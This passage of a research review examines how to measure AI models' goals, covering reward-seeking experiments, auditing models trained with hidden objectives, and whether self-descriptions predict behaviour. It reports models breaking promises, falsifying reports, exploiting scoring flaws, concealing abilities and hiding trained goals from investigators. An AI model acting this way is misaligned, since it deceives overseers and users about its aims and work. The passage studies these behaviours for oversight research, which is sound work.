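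Changing a single belief is not enough to tell two possible goals apart. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early tests. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a particular style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and adopted that style.

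Their solution was to teach two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the developer prefers single ones. Another copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants double, developer wants single) − *R*(grader wants single, developer wants double)

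A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the developer, and a negative gap means the reverse. If the model just has a general tendency to use double quotation marks, both rates rise and the effect largely cancels out of the gap.

Højmark and colleagues taught these beliefs by fine-tuning each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt is less reliable because a capable model may recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

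To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, and that version had moved towards users compared with the original model. But a method biased towards the grader could produce the same result, so changes between versions are safer evidence than the gap for any one version.

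They then compared four checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, whether its rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the grader was not involved, the gaps changed little, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to anything in the documents.

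In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents taught either that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
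|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. A persistence test with only the first set of documents would have made the late checkpoint look strongly committed to finishing its work. Results with the second set show that much of this commitment depended on what the model thought the grader rewarded.

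The experiment separates two candidate goals but does not make finer distinctions. The model might value the grader's approval in itself or seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes both. Their comparison covers only four parties, so some other influence could be stronger than any of them. The trend also comes from a single training run.

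A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Smith and colleagues warn that training a model on documents about a supposed fact does not guarantee that it believes the fact. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task, even when they could answer direct questions about them. A model that shows no gap may therefore be indifferent to the grader or may not have absorbed the documents well enough.

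The same design could test an assistant that promises to keep trying. One copy would learn that raters reward a pleasant closing message and users want a finished repair. The other would learn that raters reward a finished repair and users want a pleasant closing message. If the first copy gave up early and the second persisted, the assistant's retries would depend more on the raters' approval than on the user's needs.

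### Models with a goal that the experimenter installed

Experimenters can also train a goal into a model and then ask observers to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its outputs were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective identified it.

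Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to the model or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Others are closer to mannerisms, such as becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on.

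An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A language model judged whether any guess was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the most useful tool, which had the model continue varied raw texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A study that used only one of these groups could therefore overestimate or underestimate the observers' ability.

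One of the tools, which used a steering vector intended to make the models more honest, lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of misaligned behaviour, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. In these tests, confessions were frequently misleading evidence of a hidden goal.

Researchers could test human observers in this way by showing them conversations with these models and with unmodified ones, and asking how likely each assistant is to be trying to make the user attached to it. Without the unmodified models, a rater who suspected every assistant would appear to have excellent judgment. Each rater should give a single probability for each assistant, since ten guesses leave a lot of room for luck. If raters give a warm but unmodified assistant a 90% chance of having the hidden goal, researchers can easily measure the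 raters' error.

Yet the known answer is what the researchers trained the model to do, which may differ from what it learned. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice. This is probably a reflex rather than an attempt to mislead anyone. Similarly, a model that was meant to seek attachment may have learned only to ask personal questions. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their models showed the intended behaviours more than the original model did, but a model that had learned only a habit could also pass that check.

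An experimenter can check whether a goal lies behind the habit by blocking the usual method, as the set-shifting test does with tools. For example, if the user declines to discuss anything personal, a model that pursues attachment should try something else, such as offering to check in every day. Even models that pass this test may be easier to investigate than ordinary ones, because fine-tuning for one narrow purpose can leave unusually clear traces in a network.

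### Comparisons that do not need one true goal

Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no fact determines exactly which goal a model has, there is still a fact about how often an assistant tries again when a file is missing. Raters' predictions of that number are accurate or inaccurate however we interpret the model's goal. Cue validity and cue use can also be defined in terms of such predictions, so cue decoupling doesn't depend on whether Rajcic and Søgaard are right.

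Comparisons between models also withstand this objection if they specify the goal and the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goal-directedness measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend realistic simulations, in which researchers can observe features such as persistence without deciding what a model's inner goals are.

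Claims that one model is "more goal-directed" than another are harder to defend. For example, an assistant might get a program to pass its visible tests in 10 of 20 runs before some stage of training and in 14 of 20 afterwards, while its successes on hidden tests, which check whether the program really works, fall from 10 to 8. If its abilities have not changed, it has become better at pursuing passed tests and worse at pursuing a working program. Both statements can be true, and asking which of them describes its real goal adds no information. An experimenter who expects such a reversal should score both outcomes and ask raters to predict each separately.

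## Whether a model's descriptions of itself predict its behaviour

An assistant asked about its goals may reply "I never give up" or "My goal is to get the tests to pass", and either answer could lead an observer to expect persistence. Such a self-description is an agency cue, so researchers can measure its validity by comparing it with what the model does. Several teams have done this, mostly for traits other than persistence, and their results seem at first to conflict.

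### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models two questionnaires designed for people and had them rate each statement from 1 to 5. The Big Five Inventory measures the personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Self-Regulation Questionnaire is more relevant here because it covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned models, from small LLaMA and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

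| Behaviour | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Stereotyping | Match words such as "peace" and "violence" to two social groups | Strength of the link between a group and good or bad words |
| Overconfidence | Answer a factual question and rate confidence in the answer | Confidence compared with accuracy |
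| Inconsistency | Rate confidence in the same answer again | Difference between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user favours the opposite choice | How often the model switches to the user's choice |

Research on people gives an expected direction for most links between traits and tasks. For example, people with better self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%. Results for self-regulation were little better, with 20% of its links significant and 58% of those in the expected direction.

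Some larger models did better. Among all links, significant or not, 64% were in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller LLaMA and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3-235B result was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also changed the self-descriptions directly by telling models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested whether a model's scores predicted whether it had received the persona. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 for self-rated agreeableness (β = 3.95) but by only 1.03 for sycophancy (β = 0.03). Across three wordings of the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was sometimes significant, so the persona may have had a small effect on behaviour.

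Another persona was "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". This and similar wordings raised the model's ratings of its own self-regulation, and even more so its conscientiousness, but did not reliably change how it played the card game. The card game is a poor test of goal pursuit, so this is weak evidence of a single dissociation between how a model describes itself and how it pursues goals. If 29 cards earn 10 points each and 3 lose 50 each, turning over another card gains points on average only while more than 15 good cards remain, so a player who wants the highest score should choose 14 or 15 cards. A model that already did so would have no reason to change its answer if it became more goal-oriented.

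None of the tasks includes a setback to recover from, and most require little more than a number or a word in response. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticises this literature more generally for using behavioural tests that nobody has independently validated, or that closely resemble questionnaires. Another limitation is that each model's self-ratings varied only with the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a model rates its self-control at 4 almost every time, there is little variation for its behaviour to correlate with.

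### Goals stated at the end of a task

Arike and colleagues found that agents' words matched their actions much more closely in a simulated investment fund. At the end of the runs where agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, the researchers asked each agent what goal it was generally following. A language model classified each answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture of the two.

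The share of runs in which agents stated a drifted goal was "highly correlated" with their drift scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never stated one. GPT-4o mini, which drifted the most, stated one in a large majority of its runs when it also faced pressure to pursue profit.

This comparison covers only four models and uses averages over groups of runs. If half of an agent's runs drift and half of its answers name the wrong goal, the averages match perfectly, even if every wrong answer comes from a run that stayed on course. There was also an exception after 32 or 64 quarters of pursuing profit without outside pressure, when GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but stated a drifted goal less often.

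The agents could also read their own histories before answering. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases of its instructions, mentioned the criticism from stakeholders, and concluded that it was now choosing investments purely for their returns. A person with the same log could have written a similar summary. The match shows that agents can often describe what they have been doing, but not that they have special knowledge of their goals or could have predicted the drift.

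### Specific questions and separate conversations

The two studies differ in how specific their questions were and in whether the model described itself and did the task in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while stated intentions about a specific behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. The researchers therefore asked about each task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models, with the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

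| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five traits' correlations with the first three behaviours reached only 0.06 to 0.07, even within one conversation, so more specific questions helped a great deal. For stereotyping, however, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more biased answers. An observer who knew this could treat the stated intention as a sign of bias, but one who took it at face value would predict worse than one who ignored it.

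The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can create the correlation it is supposed to measure. The models rated themselves similarly in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other. Each questionnaire asked the model to evaluate a particular policy, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated. When the questionnaire was in a different conversation, both this influence and the correlation disappeared.

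Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive overall correlation between self-ratings and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so its good result in the earlier study is weaker evidence of stable self-knowledge. Personas made most self-ratings more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

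A model's promise to keep trying may predict its behaviour better than a general claim such as "I am a persistent assistant" in an earlier chat, because the promise usually appears in the same conversation as the work. But no study has yet checked whether a goal that an agent states in a separate conversation predicts the agent's later drift.

### When a trait score records a habit of answering

Part of the reason personality scores predict so little may be that they hardly measure personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a model's trait from its tendency to favour one end of the rating scale. Their method relies on pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If *F* is the average rating of items that express the trait, *R* is the average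 rating of items that express its opposite, and *m* is the middle of the scale, then

trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that rates the worry item 4 and the calm item 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that rates both items 4 has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. Both models would score 4 on a questionnaire with only the worry item.

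Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered a 300-item personality questionnaire. If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those with a high *F* should have a low *R*. For neuroticism, the correlation between *F* and *R* was −0.82 in people but +0.68 in models. Under the researchers' statistical model, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the differences between respondents, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

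Bias can also make a poor scale look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, models' answers seemed very consistent when nearly all items were scored in the same direction, with Cronbach's alpha from 0.85 to 0.96. The consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced. Behavioural tasks had the same problem. A model that favours whichever option is labelled "B" will seem risk-seeking if the risky option is always B, and persistent if B always means "continue".

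These percentages describe differences *between* models, so they do not show that a model has no traits. If all 56 models had similar real traits, bias would account for most of the remaining differences. Meyer and colleagues caution against concluding that models lack dispositions. Bias was smaller in proprietary models, though profiles from Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially depending on which items the researchers used.

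A questionnaire about persistence should pair "I keep going after a setback" with "I stop once a task becomes difficult". Asking the model to state a goal in its own words, as Arike and colleagues did, avoids rating scales.

### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

A model can answer without this bias and still describe AI assistants in general rather than itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. Each evaluation had many conditions. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, with academic subjects as the conditions. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

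| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
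| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. The frontier models in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at self-knowledge than smaller ones. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for a different model given the same records. This supports the idea that the agents in the investment fund could have described their goals just by reading their logs.

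The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. Given a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted that they would answer questions correctly more often. Persistence is usually seen as good too, so models would probably overstate their own.

However, none of the nine evaluations measured persistence, and the correlations concern how one model's behaviour varies between situations. A model might fail to predict which obstacles will stop it but still correctly report that it gives up less often than another model.

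### Reporting what training instilled

Models can sometimes describe dispositions that they could not have guessed from general knowledge about AI. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, which might make price count three times as much as location. The models could report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved these reports.

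A model that can describe one trained behaviour may not be able to describe its other dispositions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights could produce self-awareness of a trained behaviour, but that the representations of this self-awareness were specific to one domain. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that any improvement in self-prediction was narrow. The training also changed the behaviour, so a model's new description of itself could fit how it behaved before the training better than how it behaved afterwards.

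Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to teach models to report a much wider range of behaviours. They trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made these models describe what they had learned. Without it, Qwen3 models of every size described their trained behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate on new behaviours of similar kinds rose to 77.3% for the largest model tested.

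The adapter was less successful at getting a model to report a goal. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a rebuilt version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its outputs. The model named 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. Training had directly taught it 15 of the 16, and it had generalised to the other. But it never stated that it was trying to get high scores. The model may have learned habits with no goal behind them, or it may have had the goal but been unable to report it with an adapter that had learned to describe one behaviour per model.

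False reports are also common. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of responses from two models that concealed their abilities mentioned such concealment, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not conceal theirs. A single report would therefore only about double the odds that a model was concealing its abilities.

A model can also report an objective it was given but did not pursue. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training models to admit factual errors made them more likely to disclose hidden objectives from their prompts. However, these disclosures reflected the models' instructions, whether or not the models had followed them.

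### A test for stated goals

The case for trusting a model's self-description is strongest when the description is specific and the model gives it during the task it describes. Even then, an observer may learn nothing from it that isn't already in the action log. A test for goals would need to show whether the description improves predictions of what the model does next, especially when the model meets an obstacle.

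The program-repair task could test whether assistants' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour. Before any work begins, a researcher asks a separate copy of each assistant how many times in 20 runs it would carry on after finding a file missing, then asks the same question about a capable assistant in general. Suppose four assistants actually carry on in 4, 9, 14 and 18 runs. If each predicts 18 for itself, the last is exactly right, but the predictions have no validity as a cue because they are the same for every assistant. If they predict 8, 12, 17 and 20, all four overstate their persistence, but they are ranked correctly and observers could learn to adjust for the exaggeration. Comparing these predictions with the answers about assistants in general would show whether asking an assistant about itself improves the prediction.

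The experiment should also offer an edit that passes the visible tests but breaks a feature they don't cover. If an assistant says it wants the program to work and then knowingly makes this edit, its stated goal predicted its behaviour poorly.

During the task, the researcher can pause some runs and ask the assistant for its goal. A second model infers the goal from the log without seeing the assistant's answer. If the second model's answers predict the remaining actions as well as the assistant's do, the assistant's self-description adds no predictive value beyond the log. Other runs should continue without the question, because answering it can change the assistant's later actions. In the investment fund, GPT-4o once responded to the final question by restating its goal of cutting emissions, reviewing its portfolio and recommending the sale of the high-emission stocks it still held.

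## Varying persona style while behaviour stays fixed

Raters might expect more persistence from a warm assistant than from a terse one because of its warmth, or because it also worked harder. To measure the effect of persona style alone, an experimenter has to change how an assistant talks without changing what it does. Only one of the four common ways to change style guarantees that the assistant's actions stay the same.

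### Four ways to change style

The safest method is to let the assistant finish a repair, then rewrite its messages in a warm version and a plain one while keeping the log of actions the same. The style can't affect actions that have already happened.

The rewriting must not change the information in the messages. For a similar task, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ordinary chatbot replies in the voice of a close and supportive friend, with caring language, reassurance and an inclusive "we". It had to keep every fact, copy any code exactly and add little length. In a second set of instructions, they told it to remove warmth, including exclamation marks, encouragement and the word "together". The researchers checked 50 replies of each kind by hand.

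A study of perceived goals would need to change these instructions to keep promises and predictions out of the main comparison, and should test those separately. For example, "Don't worry, we'll get this working" is reassuring, but it is also a prediction about what the assistant will do. The rewriting model should also produce the plain version, so that raters don't compare polished messages with unpolished ones.

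Several people should check each rewritten log, because readers often disagree about which cues a text contains. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, annotators agreed 77% of the time on whether a reply expressed a desire. But most replies expressed none, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.23 for desires and 0.25 for agency, where 1 means perfect agreement.

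Prompting is quicker. The system prompt asks for a warm manner and the model redoes the task from the beginning, so any of its actions may differ. The instruction could affect the model's effort, as encouragement did in Everitt and colleagues' experiments. The warm messages in the model's context could also affect it.

Users can also undo a prompted style by asking the model to change it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, simulated users who asked an assistant to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. Prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of how much a model seeks a relationship with the user, while the scores of models under a strong steering vector changed by less than 0.25.

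Steering vectors also give finer control over the strength of a style. Kirk and colleagues trained a vector that could make Llama 3.1 70B either more or less relationship-seeking, a style that included humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. Each unit of steering raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps described in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o.

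At the steering strengths that participants later used, the model's scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's on most of 12 benchmarks, which covered areas including knowledge, mathematics and coding. But its sycophancy score, which measures its tendency to agree with users, rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants encountered. Some of the examples used to train the vector also concerned the model's goals and motivations instead of its style, so the vector may have given the model more of an aim to form relationships as well as a friendlier manner.

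Fine-tuning on style changes the model's weights, so the style lasts without a prompt or steering vector. It is also the hardest method to check, because training on one kind of text can change a model's answers to questions the text never covered.

| Method | Can it change the assistant's actions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a finished log | No | Raters watch the work without taking part in it |
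| Prompting | Yes | Users can override the style |
| Steering vector | Yes | The vector may change the model's aims as well as its manner |
| Fine-tuning on style | Yes | The effects may reach far beyond the training examples |

Some studies need live conversations, because people may judge an assistant differently when they depend on it. In these studies, a second model could rewrite each of the assistant's plain messages in another style, such as a warmer one, before the user sees it. The assistant's context keeps the plain versions, so the new wording cannot directly affect its next step. The wording could still affect it indirectly, since a user who receives a warm message may send a friendlier reply. Limiting users to a few fixed replies, such as "continue" and "stop", would reduce this effect.

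### What changes in manner did to people's judgments

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, used prompts to vary the manner of Google's Gemini 2.0. They analysed data from 115 people with an average age of about 21. Of these, 58 talked to versions that differed in warmth and competence, and 57 to versions that differed in two kinds of empathy. Warmth and competence each had three levels (minimal, medium and maximal). Participants had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations and then rated it, mostly on seven-point scales.

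Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points, of which 1.02 came from the step from minimal to medium. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but raising it from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 points for warmth.

The study did not ask raters about the chatbot's goals, and it did not keep the chatbot's behaviour fixed. The model wrote new replies under every prompt, and the competence prompts were meant to change their substance. Warmth and competence also affected each other's ratings. Maximal competence made the chatbot seem 0.86 points warmer than minimal competence, and maximal warmth made it seem 0.40 points more competent. In a study of persistence, raters might similarly expect a warm assistant to finish a repair because they consider it more skilled. Asking them separately about its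 skill would reveal this.

The topic of conversation also affected how human-like the chatbot seemed. In the warmth and competence group, its average human-likeness was 4.09 when people discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle and 3.32 when they discussed biology or history. That gap is more than half the size of the warmth effect, so experimenters should use the same tasks for every style.

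A larger experiment, with 1,101 participants, tested whether AnthroBench measures something that users notice. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours* introduced AnthroBench, an automated evaluation that records how often a model shows 14 human-like behaviours. Participants talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show these behaviours often and the other rarely. They then answered four of the Godspeed anthropomorphism items, none of which concerns goals.

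| Godspeed item (1 to 5) | Human-like behaviour often | Human-like behaviour rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Fake / natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial / lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machinelike / humanlike | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious / conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.25 |

These prompts changed much more than tone. One described the model as sentient, with a body, a personal history, desires and agency, and instructed it to agree if a user invited it for a run. The other instructed it never to claim any of these things. Participants who thought the first version had desires might simply have believed its claims. The conversations also gave neither version a task it could fail and retry, so the experiment could not have measured persistence.

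AnthroBench's results also show why experimenters should check a style over a whole conversation. In simulated five-turn conversations with ordinary models, nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening turn in at least half the cases. Human-like replies also tended to follow other human-like replies. Two versions that differ only slightly at first may therefore differ greatly by the time a user has to decide whether to trust them.

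### A month with a steered assistant

Most people form an opinion of an assistant over weeks. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the steered Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used a version steered at one of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The main comparison was between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones.

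After the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions rated how conscious AI assistants seem 11.0 points higher, out of 100. They also scored 4.9 points higher on a set of questions about whether AI assistants actually are conscious, have feelings and are self-aware. These questions were about AI assistants in general, so people's experience with one assistant affected their opinion of others.

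In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and the effect on belief was only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change in belief requires repeated exposure. But the single-session group answered the belief questions about a month after their session, so an early effect could have faded.

Across the five strengths tested, people found the moderately relationship-seeking assistant (+0.5) the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the strongest version put some of them off. An experiment that compared only a neutral assistant with an extremely warm one could therefore underestimate how much warmth affects people.

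One result from Kirk and colleagues comes close to testing style while ability stays fixed. About half their participants had an assistant with no access to their previous conversations. When asked whether it seemed to remember those conversations, people in this group with a relationship-seeking version gave ratings 13.2 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one. The friendlier style created a false impression of what the assistant could do, perhaps partly because the assistant talked as though it remembered. However, Kirk and colleagues do not report what people thought the assistant was trying to achieve, and its behaviour was not fixed, given the change in sycophancy.

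The trial may contain data on persistence. Half the participants discussed political questions, and the assistant had instructions to argue for one side. Researchers could count how often each version kept arguing for that side after a participant objected. A more sycophantic version might stop arguing sooner, even as users came to see it as more like a friend.

### A persona in the Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was human. The basic prompt gave the model the goal of convincing the judge that it was human. A longer prompt added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

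| Model | Judged human with the persona | Judged human without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 185 of 254 games (73%) | 50 of 141 games (35%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 139 of 247 games (56%) | 47 of 123 games (38%) |

The persona therefore added 37 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for Llama, though both prompts gave the models the same goal. When explaining their choices, judges most often cited writing style, such as a typo or an informal phrase. Jones and Bergen had selected this persona because it did best among five prompts in an earlier study, so an ordinary persona would probably have a smaller effect.

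The experiment did not hold behaviour fixed, because the persona changed what the models said as well as how they said it. For example, a model playing a shy student may withhold knowledge that would give it away. Judges also answered a question about humanity rather than goals. The two are hard to separate in this test, even in principle, because the model's goal was to sound human, and a better style achieved that more often. A study of perceived goal-directedness needs a goal that style cannot achieve, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

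### When a warmer model gives worse answers

The main objection to all methods that rerun the model is that changing its style can change its behaviour. The strongest evidence comes from the final version of the warmth-training study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, intending to keep the content exactly the same, and fine-tuned five models on them, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They then asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

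The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, even though the facts in their training text had not changed. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, while the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the sets of questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to about 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

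Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the accuracy gap. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only slightly, to 7.0 points. Three models fine-tuned on cold replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the gap. But the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Using a system prompt to make models warmer also lowered accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

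Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona had little effect on sycophancy, but they set the persona only through prompts, and their moral dilemmas had no correct answer. How much a persona changes behaviour may depend on the method and the task, so experimenters have to measure the effect for the models and tasks they use.

The choice of behavioural test matters too. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. An experimenter who checked only those benchmarks would have concluded that the training had changed nothing but style.

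The same mistake is easy to make with persistence, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not test. A warm assistant might retry just as often as a plain one when it works alone. But if the user writes "I think it's fixed now" while the tests are still failing, a warm assistant that avoids contradicting people might agree and stop. An experimenter should therefore compare the two styles with and without a mistaken user.

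### Showing that behaviour did not change

Many researchers mistakenly conclude that two groups are the same because they found no significant difference between them. A small study will often miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this problem in their own test, which a machine passes if judges do no better than chance. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention. Judges took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they could detect a large difference between a machine and a person.

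That check does not rule out smaller differences. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42%) among participants recruited online. This was not significantly below 50%, but a 90% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 33% to 51%. The results are therefore consistent with a model that judges find as convincing as a person, but also with one that loses two games in three.

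An *equivalence test* assumes that behaviour differs by a meaningful amount unless the data rule that out. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the chosen margin, the data support the claim that behaviour was practically the same.

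Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a warm style changes an assistant's retry rate and chooses a margin of 10 percentage points either way. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the retry rates of the plain and warm versions and each has *n* runs, the approximate interval is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ± 1.645 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*]

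| Runs per style | Plain | Warm | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 45% | −11 to +41 points | No | No |
| 400 | 60% | 58% | −4 to +8 points | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 60% | 56% | +1 to +7 points | Yes | Yes |

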